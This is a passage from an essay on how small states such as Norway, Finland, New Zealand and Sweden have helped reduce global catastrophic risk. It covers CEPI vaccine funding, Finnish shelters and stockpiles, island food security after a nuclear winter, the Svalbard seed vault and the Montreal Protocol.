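| Japan | 125 | 17% | 1.0 |
| Germany | 102 | 14% | 1.2 |
| Wellcome | 100 | 14% | – |
| Gates Foundation | 100 | 14% | – |
| European Commission | 90 | 12% | 0.2 |
| Britain, Canada, Australia and Belgium | 29 | 4% | 0.2 |

Prime Minister Erna Solberg announced a $70 million increase in Norway's contribution at a G20 summit in July 2017. Japan, Germany and the two foundations had already joined, so Norway did not respond to their arrival by paying less. None of the companies and universities that CEPI was funding in 2019 was Norwegian. Both facts count against the prediction that small states underpay and favour projects at home, although the government did get a headquarters and some prestige. The Norwegian government said in *Norway intensifies efforts to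 fight global disease outbreaks* that having CEPI in Oslo would strengthen the country's leading role in global health.

The Gates Foundation and Wellcome could probably have started a similar fund without Norway. But CEPI hoped to raise its first billion dollars by the end of 2017 and was still short two years later. Other donors evidently would not have covered Norway's share, so most of the Norwegian money probably added to the total.

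### What CEPI funded before and during Covid-19

By November 2019 CEPI was supporting 19 vaccine candidates and three general vaccine technologies, at a potential cost of more than $450 million. The candidates were for Lassa fever, Nipah, Rift Valley fever, chikungunya and MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Because nobody can tell in advance which design will work, CEPI backed several for each disease and paid as the projects met milestones.

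One of these projects, Valneva's chikungunya vaccine, received an American licence in 2023, the first for any vaccine against the disease. Regulators suspended the licence in August 2025 after reports of serious side effects. CEPI's first three targets, MERS, Lassa and Nipah, still have no licensed vaccine.

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. By 23 January, when there were 581 confirmed cases worldwide, CEPI had started three vaccine projects. It gave Moderna nearly $1 million that month. Another early project, at the University of Queensland, ended in December 2020 because the vaccine caused false positives in HIV tests. CEPI later committed up to $399 million to the American company Novavax and supported manufacturers in China, India and South Korea.

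The United States spent more than $10 billion on Covid-19 vaccines through Operation Warp Speed. It paid Moderna roughly a thousand times as much for development as CEPI did, so CEPI's grant can hardly have mattered to that vaccine. CEPI made its main commitment to Novavax in May 2020, about two months before the United States promised the company $1.6 billion. The earlier commitment may have saved some time, but the WHO did not approve the Novavax vaccine for emergency use until December 2021, when other vaccines were already widely available.

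CEPI's early money probably mattered most at Oxford University. Before the pandemic, CEPI had promised $19 million to Oxford and the drug company Janssen for work on MERS, Lassa and Nipah. Oxford's method uses a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry a gene from the dangerous virus into the body. Because MERS and COVID-19 are both caused by coronaviruses, the researchers already knew which gene to use and how people responded to a similar vaccine. By January 2022, AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied 2.5 billion doses of the Oxford vaccine to 170 countries, with about two-thirds of the doses going to poorer countries. Halabi and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccine saved six million lives in its first year.

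Six million lives a year is about 115,000 a week. If the MERS grant brought the vaccine forward by a week, it could have saved tens of thousands of people, allowing for other vaccines replacing some of the doses. But Halabi and colleagues do not show how much time the grant saved. Their article grew out of a review of CEPI's contracts and relied on CEPI's documents and interviews with nine of its own people. British public funds had also supported the Oxford technology.

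### COVAX and the dispute over fair access

In 2020, CEPI, the WHO, UNICEF and Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines jointly. Wealthy governments would pay for their own doses, and 92 poorer countries would get subsidised ones. COVAX aimed to distribute two billion doses by the end of 2021. It had shipped about 1.1 billion by mid-January 2022 and 1.72 billion by that September, according to Halabi and colleagues.

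Governments that bought directly from manufacturers caused most of the delay. By March 2021 the United States had contracts for more than a billion doses. India, where COVAX's main supplier had its factories, restricted exports that spring. Norway was a prominent supporter of COVAX but got its own doses mainly through the European Union's direct contracts.

CEPI had tried to prevent this through its contracts. Manufacturers had to offer COVAX first chance to buy the output that CEPI paid for. Some had to charge poorer countries less, and others had to set prices at production cost plus a fixed margin. In its larger agreements, CEPI could transfer a project to another company if the first broke its promises, and it could audit AstraZeneca's claim to be selling at no profit.

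Halabi and colleagues found that CEPI got its best terms from universities and small companies. Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi mostly preferred deals with rich governments, which offered better returns and attached fewer conditions. Campaigners thought CEPI had given in too easily. In 2019 Médecins Sans Frontières, one of its original supporters, protested that CEPI had dropped firm commitments on prices when it revised its access policy. Strict terms could drive away the companies with the most experience and the largest factories, while loose ones could let rich countries take vaccines that CEPI had helped to pay for.

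The campaigners' complaint is partly justified, but stricter contracts would not have solved the main problem. CEPI's $1 million gave it almost no leverage over Moderna, which agreed to supply COVAX only in May 2021. A contract with a company also does not stop a government from banning vaccine exports. Fair distribution therefore depended on the great powers' restraint, even though CEPI did not need their permission to develop vaccines.

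### A vaccine in a hundred days

Regulators first authorised a Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's sequence. CEPI wants to cut this to 100 days after a new threat is identified, a goal G7 and G20 leaders have endorsed. CEPI cites an estimate that vaccines at that speed could have saved more than eight million lives (allAfrica, *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*).

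Most of the time saved comes from work done before an outbreak. CEPI funds research on whole families of viruses, so that scientists already know which protein a vaccine should imitate. It also funds platforms, standard ways of making vaccines in which little but the genetic instructions changes from one disease to the next. Regulators can examine a platform's safety and production data in advance.

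When a new virus appears, scientists sequence its genome and put the relevant gene into a vaccine platform. A factory makes small batches for animal tests and human trials. Clinics that already have a trial plan recruit volunteers, and regulators review results as they arrive. Meanwhile, manufacturers start large-scale production before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. CEPI hopes to secure regional manufacturing capacity for one to two billion doses.

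The human trial is probably the hardest step to shorten. If people need two doses three weeks apart and another two weeks to develop a full immune response, the process takes five of the 14 weeks for each volunteer. There would often be no time to see who falls ill, so regulators might have to authorise emergency use based on antibody levels. They could do this more confidently if a vaccine against a related virus had already protected people.

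An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has severely tested the system in 2026. No licensed vaccine covers the species responsible, Bundibugyo virus. On 19 May, CEPI was already calling the outbreak deeply concerning. 100 days later, it announced up to $16.5 million for a fifth vaccine candidate, which had not yet entered human trials, in *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September, when there was still no licensed vaccine.

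CEPI had not claimed that it could already meet the 100-day target, and it credits its earlier investments with speeding up its response. But scientists had identified Bundibugyo virus in 2007, and at its launch CEPI planned to look into vaccines against several strains of Ebola. If a known virus can kill thousands of people before a vaccine is ready, CEPI is probably still a long way from having a vaccine ready within 100 days for an unknown one.

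### The 2026 appeal and the missing donors

CEPI's next strategy covers 2027 to 2031 and would cost $3.6 billion. When CEPI published the strategy in February 2026, it had $1.1 billion, some of it carried over from earlier funding by its philanthropic backers, and asked for another $2.5 billion. At a summit in March 2022, its previous appeal raised about $1.6 billion of the $3.5 billion it wanted. Devex reported that CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, hoped donors would give more in later years.

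In May 2026 the European Union promised €73.7 million and Singapore $12 million. In September CEPI (2026) announced a billion kroner ($106 million) from Norway, up to £100 million from Britain, and continued support from Ethiopia. These pledges total roughly $340 million, less than a seventh of the $2.5 billion.

Norway's new pledge is about $19 per inhabitant, while Singapore's and Britain's are about $2. Singapore is richer per head than Norway, or nearly as rich, at the exchange rates used earlier, so wealth does not explain the gap between them. Norwegians' high trust in strangers might explain it, but so might Norway's long tradition of foreign aid. The new pledge is well below the 1.6 billion kroner that Norway had promised by 2019, even before adjusting for inflation.

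Cuts elsewhere may do more damage than a shortfall at CEPI. CEPI usually takes a vaccine through phase 2 and into a trial stockpile, then depends on others to pay for large trials, purchase and delivery. Gavi is the most important buyer for poor countries. The Trump administration has ended American funding for Gavi, and Britain and Norway have reduced their pledges, according to the Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap*. Gavi (2026) reports pledges of $9 billion for 2026–2030, short of the $11.9 billion it wanted. In August 2025 the United States also began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

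Norway could help fill a gap of a few hundred million dollars in early research, but it cannot replace American spending on late-stage trials and factories. Its smaller pledge to Gavi does not suggest that it intends to try.

### Why this suited Norway, and how far it covers engineered pandemics

Epidemic vaccines suited a small rich state because they were badly neglected and the cost was easy to divide. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* puts the minimum cost of taking vaccines against epidemic diseases through early phase 2 trials at $2.8–3.7 billion. Norway's first $192 million was about 5 to 7 per cent of that, enough to pay for several candidates even if other donors gave little. No government could block the research by refusing to join, whereas one country's refusal can keep the nuclear test ban out of force. Norway also had respected public health scientists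 and no large vaccine industry that it might have seemed to be subsidising.

CEPI works on more than natural outbreaks. Its 2026 appeal also mentioned risks that AI might increase, and a vaccine platform works the same way whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory. But someone who designed a virus to cause harm could change the protein that existing vaccines imitate, choose a virus family that CEPI has not studied, or release several viruses at once.

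Even a vaccine developed in 100 days could come too late. If cases double every week, an outbreak grows about 20,000-fold in 100 days. If they double every three days, a single case could in theory become eight billion, although people would change their behaviour long before that. At that speed, much of the damage would be done by day 100, and distributing the vaccine would take months more. Governments would need protective equipment and ways to keep food, power and water going until enough people had been vaccinated.

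Vaccines also don't prevent an attack or a laboratory accident. Prevention depends on who can obtain dangerous viruses and the DNA to make them, and on how laboratories handle these materials. Norway can regulate its own laboratories, but most of the relevant laboratories and DNA suppliers are in other countries.

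## Preparedness in Finland and New Zealand, and the Svalbard seed vault

Some countries try to survive catastrophes as well as prevent them. Finland has planned for long interruptions to imports, food and power since the Cold War. New Zealand has done much less, but its location and farms might let it feed itself when most countries could not. Norway stores backup samples of other countries' seeds inside a mountain on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago.

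### Stocks, shelters and courses in Finland

Finnish officials call their approach comprehensive security. Ministries, municipalities, companies, voluntary groups and citizens all have tasks in an emergency and plan for them together. According to the European Commission, the duty to prepare comes from the Emergency Powers Act, the Rescue Act and other laws. Companies' duties vary by industry. Under a 2008 law, drug makers, importers and hospitals must stock enough important medicines for three to ten months of normal use. Many other companies voluntarily join planning groups in which competitors work out how to keep electricity, food or payments going.

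Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, founded in 1993, manages the state's own stocks and pays for them with a small charge on energy. In 2018 the government set targets of five months' supply of imported fuel and six months' supply of grain. Stocks of that size would probably be enough if the Baltic Sea were blocked or one harvest failed, but the soot from a large nuclear war could damage harvests for several years.

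When Covid-19 reached Finland, the agency released masks and other protective equipment from its stocks to hospitals in March 2020. Some of the masks had expired, and hospitals used them up faster than planners had expected. The agency then made deals worth roughly €10 million with two Finnish intermediaries who had little experience in the trade. When the first large shipment arrived from China in April, tests showed that the masks were unsuitable for hospitals, and the head of the agency resigned within days. The stock had given Finland some time while other countries were competing for masks, but the agency had not renewed it properly or arranged a reliable way to refill it.

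The shelters are in better condition. Finland has required them under apartment blocks and office buildings since the 1950s. Reuters' *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023) reports that those 50,500 shelters can hold 4.8 million people, about 87 per cent of the population. The Finnish standards association SFS's *Civil defence shelters must be up to par during crisis* (2022) had put the number of shelters at about 54,000, so the authorities had been overcounting by several thousand. Owners may use a shelter for storage or hobbies but must be able to clear it within 72 hours. IEU Monitoring (2025) reported that the interior ministry later studied 245 inspection records and found a small number of shelters that would miss this deadline, often because of negligence. One example was a broken sewer valve that could not be repaired in three days.

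Finland has never had to use this network in a nuclear war, so the evidence that it would work comes from physics. Radiation from fallout drops to about a tenth each time the number of hours since the explosion increases sevenfold. After two days it is about a hundredth of its level at one hour, so a few days underground prevent most of the dose. Sweden has about 64,000 shelters with room for seven million people, according to *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, from the Swedish civil defence agency MCF, and Switzerland has shelter places for practically everyone. None of the three countries could feed its people underground through a nuclear winter.

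Since 1961 the Finnish armed forces have also invited politicians, executives, senior officials, editors and union leaders to national defence courses lasting about three and a half weeks. Around 200 people attend each year. The United States would need about 12,000 places a year to reach the same share of its population, so a small country can do this more thoroughly. Graduates know whom to call in a crisis, but there is little evidence on how much better they handle one.

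Finland kept all this up after the Cold War, while Sweden, which is about as rich and trusting, ran down most of its emergency stocks. Wealth and trust therefore do not explain Finland's choice. Finland has a long border with Russia and fought off a Soviet invasion in the Second World War, and its governments never concluded that the danger had passed.

### The Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament set up the Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2000. It has 17 members. Once in each parliamentary term the government presents a report on long-term questions, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. It also studies new technologies and advises other committees. It rarely handles bills and has no control over the budget, which may be why the parties cooperate in it more easily than elsewhere. It also means that ministers can ignore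 its advice with few consequences, and the committee did not prevent the agency's masks from expiring.

The Finnish parliament's committee for the future has served well as an example to other countries. Chile, Lithuania and Uruguay have since created similar committees, and Uruguay modelled its own on Finland's. The Finnish parliament hosted the first world summit of these committees in 2022, and Uruguay hosted the second in 2023. Since Chile and Uruguay have little in common with Finland, this is fairly good evidence of policy diffusion. But a parliament can set up a committee cheaply and without offending anybody, while a country that copied Finland's stockpiles would have to pay for them every year.

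### Preparedness scores, trust and Covid-19

Before Covid-19, experts scored countries on their readiness for an epidemic, using measures such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) tested whether these scores had predicted anything, using data from 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021.

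They started from estimates of infections and deaths that allow for under-reporting. They then calculated how many infections each country would have had if it had been average in seasonal conditions, altitude, income, population density and probable earlier exposure to related viruses. For deaths per infection, they adjusted for age and then for income, body weight, smoking and several other influences on health. They compared the adjusted figures with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time. Since 28 comparisons are likely to produce a few chance associations, they required a p-value below 0.0018 (the usual 0.05 divided by 28) to call a result significant.

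The preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infections or with deaths per infection. Burundi and the Dominican Republic scored low but had low adjusted rates of both. Countries where people trusted the government or each other had fewer infections, though not fewer deaths per infection. Trust between people accounted for 16.5 per cent of the variation in infections, and trust in government for 7.4 per cent. About 61 per cent remained unexplained.

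Bollyky and colleagues also estimated how many fewer infections the world would have had if every country had at least the level of trust they reported for Denmark, assuming that higher trust caused lower infection rates. There would have been 12.9 per cent fewer infections with Danish trust in government (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8) and 40.3 per cent fewer with Danish trust between people (24.3 to 51.4). In the second case, infections would have fallen from 433 per 1,000 people to about 260.

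People who trust their neighbours might follow the rules because they expect others to follow them too. In middle-income and rich countries, higher trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates. But trust was already associated with fewer infections in the period up to October 2020, before vaccines were available, so vaccination cannot be the whole explanation.

### Reasons to doubt that trust was the cause

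The Lancet study compares countries, not individuals, and Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design it to find causes. Countries with little trust between people tend to have more inequality and corruption. A poor worker in an unequal country may catch the virus because he cannot afford to stay at home, however much he trusts his neighbours. Bollyky and colleagues tested each measure separately, so their results do not show how much of the association would remain if inequality and corruption were held constant.

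The timing of the trust surveys is another problem. They date from 2017 to 2021, so some responses came after the pandemic had begun. People may have come to trust their government more because it handled the first months well.

The finding that preparedness made no difference is also open to challenge. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries counted their infections and deaths more fully. A country that counts most of its deaths will look worse than an equally hard-hit country that misses half of them. The Lancet study used a model to correct for this, but any remaining error would tend to hide the benefits of preparedness.

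Trust among strangers is low in Singapore, yet the country had the lowest ratio of deaths to infections in the study and a low infection rate. A capable government that people accept seems to have been enough there. One country cannot overturn an average across 177, but Singapore shows that a country can do well without high trust among strangers.

### Sweden and New Zealand

Sweden and New Zealand are both high-trust states, but they handled the first year of the pandemic very differently. In March 2020 New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners and ordered people to stay at home, aiming to eliminate the virus. Sweden kept primary schools, shops and restaurants open and relied mainly on advice. By the end of 2020 New Zealand had recorded about 25 deaths and Sweden almost 10,000, close to 200 times as many per head. Norway and Finland are much fairer comparisons for Sweden than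 a remote island like New Zealand, and Sweden's death rate was roughly ten times that of either.

Sweden's commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that the voluntary approach had been broadly right but that the government should have taken stronger measures early on. Defenders of the policy point out that, by several estimates, Sweden's excess mortality over 2020–22 as a whole was among the lowest in Europe. New Zealand's was close to zero, because most people had been vaccinated before the virus spread widely in 2022.

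High trust therefore did not determine either government's policy, but it made both policies easier to carry out. Swedes largely followed advice, and New Zealanders accepted some of the strictest rules in the world. In Sweden, trust may also have delayed a correction, because people gave the health agency the benefit of the doubt while deaths were rising.

New Zealand's geography also helped it. A ranking of 20 island nations as pandemic refuges, reported by Newswise, linked these countries' early results against Covid-19 to how few visitors they receive and how far they are from other land. New Zealand had not planned to use this advantage. Boyd and Wilson (2021) note in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* that its pandemic plan focused on influenza and that decision-makers had not considered closing the border or running quarantine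 hotels.

### Islands after a nuclear or volcanic winter

Matt Boyd, an independent researcher, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago, have also studied which islands could survive a sudden loss of sunlight. Soot from burning cities or sulphur from a very large volcanic eruption could rise into the upper atmosphere, cool the planet and ruin harvests. Islands in the Southern Hemisphere should cool less, because the surrounding ocean holds heat and most nuclear targets are far to the north.

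Boyd and Wilson took estimates of how much food energy 38 island nations produce per person and reduced them using published crop models for three sizes of nuclear war. They then selected the islands that would still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. In the most severe case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only five islands met this threshold. The table gives the figures from their preprint, some of which changed slightly on publication.

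| Island nation | Food energy before (kcal per person per day) | After a severe nuclear winter | Energy self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 320% |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 76% |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 88% |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | – |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | – |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 1,948 | 16% |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | 184% |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | 49% |

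They then ranked these eight on 13 indicators, including food, energy, manufacturing, political stability and social cohesion, and averaged the ranks. Australia came first, New Zealand second and Iceland third. The order is only a rough guide, because every indicator has the same weight, even the share of people who use the internet, which would mean little if the undersea cables and data centres had failed.

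New Zealand has so much food because it normally exports most of what it produces. After a severe nuclear winter, its farms could feed about four million people in addition to its own five million. The milk powder it now exports would alone provide about 90 per cent of the calories New Zealanders eat. Researchers disagree about how severe the winter would be. The scenarios in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* range from no climatic effect to a 61 per cent fall in New Zealand's yields. Some researchers expect a full war between the United States and Russia to produce far less than 150 million tonnes of soot. A milder winter would leave New Zealand with a larger surplus.

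### Fuel, spare parts and what the government has done

New Zealand may find it easier to grow food than to move it. The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its diesel and other refined fuel. Tractors, milk tankers and the ships between its two main islands run on diesel, and almost all food travels by road. The country also imports tyres, lubricating oil, fertiliser, electronics and most spare parts for farm and dairy machinery. If trade stopped, it could produce milk powder only for as long as its drying plants kept working. Boyd and Wilson think the country could sink to something like an eighteenth-century farming society, and they reject Toby Ord's suggestion that it would probably keep most of its technology and institutions. Wilson has warned of "false security", according to The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’*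 (2023).

A wider review supports this caution. In *No Place to Hide?* (2026), Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, including Boyd, examined 152 documents on nuclear war, eruptions, pandemics, power grid failures and other catastrophes. They found no country that was resilient to all of them. Isolation helps against a pandemic but makes it harder to get replacement transformers after a solar storm. Their review names Australia most often, but they note that Australia and New Zealand appear frequently partly because a small group of researchers keeps studying them. Uruguay might be as resilient, but few people have studied it.

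The New Zealand government has moved slowly. Its 2019 disaster strategy does not mention global catastrophic risks, and in 2021 its national risk register was secret. When the university announced the island study, Boyd said that he and Wilson knew of no plan for such a catastrophe, or of any priorities for rationing (University of Otago (2023)). In August 2025 officials published a draft briefing on hazards. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025) complained in *New government document on hazards* that it left out nuclear winter, large volcanic winters and AI. In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, Boyd and Wilson (2026) call the final version, tabled in parliament in February 2026, a clear improvement, although it still covers only selected hazards.

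New Zealand's most concrete measure is a rule that, since January 2025, has required fuel importers to keep about four weeks' supply of petrol and three weeks' supply of diesel in the country. New Zealand has also met part of its international obligation to hold oil reserves by buying rights to oil stored abroad, which would be useless if no tanker came. In May 2026, while the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz was disrupting fuel supplies, researchers were still asking for a national register of vulnerabilities and a parliamentary commissioner for catastrophic risk, according to Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*. New Zealand is rich and well governed enough to do this work, and Wilson blames a lack of political will for what remains undone.

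### The seed vault on Svalbard

About 1,700 gene banks worldwide store seeds of crops and their wild relatives. Breeders use these seeds to develop plants that resist a new disease or tolerate a hotter climate. A war, a fire or a few years without money for refrigeration can destroy a collection. Norway opened the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in 2008 so that gene banks could store duplicates of their seeds there. The seeds sit in sealed packets at −18 °C, and the permafrost around the chambers would keep them frozen for a long time if the power failed.

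Norway owns the building, but the institutions that send seeds still own them, and the vault cannot give them to anyone else (News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026)). This rule was necessary because poorer countries had long accused foreign companies of profiting from their crops. An earlier plan for an international vault on Svalbard failed around 1990, when governments could not agree on who had rights to the seeds. A treaty on plant genetic resources largely settled that dispute in 2004, and Norway then moved quickly to build the vault.

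By the end of 2025, 131 institutions had deposited seeds, according to NordGen, the Nordic gene bank that operates the vault. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026) reports that the collection reached 1,401,285 samples in June 2026. The vault has room for 4.5 million. The United States, Russia and North Korea have all sent seeds. They evidently trust Norway to look after the seeds, but they do not need to trust it much, because only the depositor can open its boxes.

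The Svalbard seed vault cost about 45 million kroner to build (about $9 million at the time), less than a twentieth of Norway's first pledge to CEPI. That proved too little, as rain and meltwater ran into the entrance tunnel in 2016 and froze. The water did not reach the seeds, but Norway spent roughly 200 million kroner on a waterproof tunnel and other improvements.

The Syrian war showed that the system works. ICARDA, an international centre for farming in dry regions, kept one of the world's most important collections of wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas near Aleppo. It had sent copies of most of it to Svalbard before the fighting cut its staff off from the gene bank. In 2015 it took back about 38,000 samples, the first withdrawal from the vault, and it withdrew more in 2017 and 2019. Its scientists grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, restocked their gene banks and returned fresh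 copies to Svalbard. Other institutions held duplicates of part of the collection, but without the vault ICARDA would have had to piece the collection together from many places.

Ukraine is now using the vault in the same way. In October 2026 it deposited 773 samples, its first deposit since Russia's full-scale invasion. About a tenth of its national collection is on Svalbard, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*.

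The vault would do little against a sudden famine. It holds around 700 million seeds, at about 500 per typical sample. If they were all wheat, they would weigh about 28 tonnes and feed a town of 40,000 people for a day. Farmers would have to multiply the seeds first. If each seed yields 40 and a hectare needs 3.5 million, six good harvests would turn one sample into enough to sow about 600,000 hectares. That is fast enough to replace a variety lost to disease, but after a nuclear war people would starve long before the sixth harvest. The vault helps with recovery after a catastrophe, provided that enough farmers, breeders and transport survive to use it. It does not protect against a human pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

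### Preparing at home and leading others

A country that protects only its own people does little directly to reduce global catastrophic risk. Finland has less than 0.1 per cent of the world's population, and its shelters do not make a nuclear war less likely. Domestic preparation can even harm other countries if it means buying scarce goods during a crisis, as many governments did with masks in 2020. Buying stocks before a crisis helps other countries, because the buyer then has less need to compete with them for supplies.

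The Finnish model has spread, mostly since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. At the European Commission's request, former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö delivered a report on civil and military readiness in October 2024. The Commission's strategy, published five months later, adopted much of his approach, including joint planning with companies, larger stockpiles and advice that households be able to manage alone for 72 hours. Estonia has required shelters in large new buildings since July 2026, with a threshold of 1,200 square metres, the same as Finland's for housing. SFS reports that Finns have also taken a leading part in writing an international standard for shelters.

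Fear of Russia did more than Finland's example to create demand for these policies, and Estonia would probably have built shelters without that example. Finland contributed a tested system that others could adopt quickly, much as the seismologists in Geneva had a monitoring design ready when a test ban became possible. Most of the measures that have spread are suited to war, sabotage and power cuts. Finland has no comparable system for a winter lasting several years or an engineered pandemic, so other countries cannot copy one.

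Norway's vault is the clearest case of leadership, because more than a hundred institutions use it and it would be valuable even if nobody built another. It was also unusually easy to create, since it was cheap, threatened nobody's interests and needed a cold, stable and trusted place, which Norway already had.

New Zealand could also help the rest of the world even if no other country followed its example. If a catastrophe destroyed industry across the Northern Hemisphere, a surviving society with universities, factories and working institutions could keep the setback from becoming permanent. Australia is larger, has far more food and exports energy, so New Zealand would matter most if Australia also failed. That could happen because Australia hosts American intelligence facilities that an enemy might attack. But New Zealand could help only if it kept its farms and transport running for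 years without imports, and importers are required to hold enough diesel for about three weeks of normal use.

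## Sweden's research institutes and the protection of the ozone layer

Since the 1960s Sweden has publicly funded institutes that study war, the environment and the distant future. In return it might hope for early warning of dangers and more influence over how the world deals with them. The clearest case of research leading to a treaty that reduced a global danger is the protection of the ozone layer. Sweden helped negotiate that treaty, but most of the scientists whose research led to it worked in other countries.

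### From spray cans to a draft treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, argued that this ozone was being destroyed by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift upwards intact until strong sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Industry rejected the idea, but the US National Academy of Sciences confirmed it in 1976, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*. Molina and Rowland later shared a Nobel Prize with Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who had earned his doctorate in Stockholm before moving abroad.

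In January 1978 Sweden became the first country to ban CFC spray cans, as EarthSky's *Sweden went 1st in banning aerosol sprays on January 23, 1978* recounts. Norway, Canada and the United States introduced bans at about the same time. American agencies had proposed theirs in May 1977, so they did not copy Sweden. Sweden made no CFCs and used well under 1 per cent of the world's supply, so its ban cost it little and did almost nothing for the ozone layer directly. The ban in the United States, the largest producer, mattered far more.

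The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for international ozone research in 1977, and treaty talks began in Stockholm in January 1982. In April 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed an annex that would limit CFCs. UNEP's *Possible Contents of Annexes and/or Protocols* (1983) prints it after three American annexes, none of which required anyone to cut emissions. The American annexes dealt with research and information exchange, and listed substances that might affect ozone.

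| | Nordic draft, 1983 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | End the use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, except where essential | No separate rule |
| Other uses | Limit emissions from foam, refrigeration and solvents with the best practicable technology | No separate rule |
| Total quantity | No limit | Halve production and consumption of five CFCs by 1999; freeze three halons |
| Timetable | Each country sets its own date for spray cans | Fixed dates, with a ten-year delay for developing countries |
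| Trade with non-members | No rule | Restrictions |
| Reporting | Production, capacity and spray-can use | Production, imports and exports |

The Nordic draft was much weaker than the protocol that governments eventually signed, and it asked other countries to do what its sponsors had already done. Later in 1983 the United States, with new leadership at its environmental agency, came to support a ban on spray cans and joined the Nordic countries, Canada and Switzerland in what became the Toronto Group. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity instead. European factories had spare capacity, so the cap would have cost them as little as a spray-can ban would have cost the Toronto Group.

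The two sides could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no controls. Twenty countries signed it, but most were slow to ratify it. UNEP still considers it an important precedent because it was the first time governments agreed in principle to deal with a global environmental problem before its effects were felt.

### Whose protocol it was

Two months later three British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody proved that CFCs were responsible until after the protocol was signed, but the news alarmed the public and made delay harder to defend. According to the Rapid Transition Alliance, American business opposed new controls until 1986, when DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had found alternative chemicals. The US government then led the push for deep cuts. UNEP's Egyptian director, Mostafa Tolba, brokered the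 figures in private meetings with the main delegations, and an Austrian diplomat, Winfried Lang, chaired the talks. Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987.

There would almost certainly have been a protocol without the Nordic countries, because the largest producer was in favour and an ozone hole had appeared over Antarctica. The Nordic countries contributed mainly in 1982 and 1983, when they kept controls on the agenda while the United States was offering only research. As a result, governments had already spent years arguing about controls by the time the Americans began to push for deep cuts. This may have brought the protocol forward by a year or two. Even one year mattered, because the world was then making roughly a million tonnes of CFCs a year, and CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about a century.

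The Nordic countries had no CFC producers to protect, an advantage that small countries often have. This helped more than wealth and trust, which had little to do with their action to protect the ozone layer.

### What the protocol achieved

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of success, because it depends heavily on the weather. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 27 million square kilometres, because the winds that isolate the Antarctic air were unusually strong. It would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels, according to a NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of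 NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

The amount of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica is better evidence. It peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Under the 2022 projections, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. American scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s.

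In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the protocol, in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* cites research that the protocol delayed the growth of human influence on the climate by 7 to 12 years. A 2016 amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and also warm the planet. It should avoid another 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026*.

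The protocol still has a gap in that it exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) dispute that assumption, and the 2022 scientific assessment also found larger emissions than expected.

### The peace research institute

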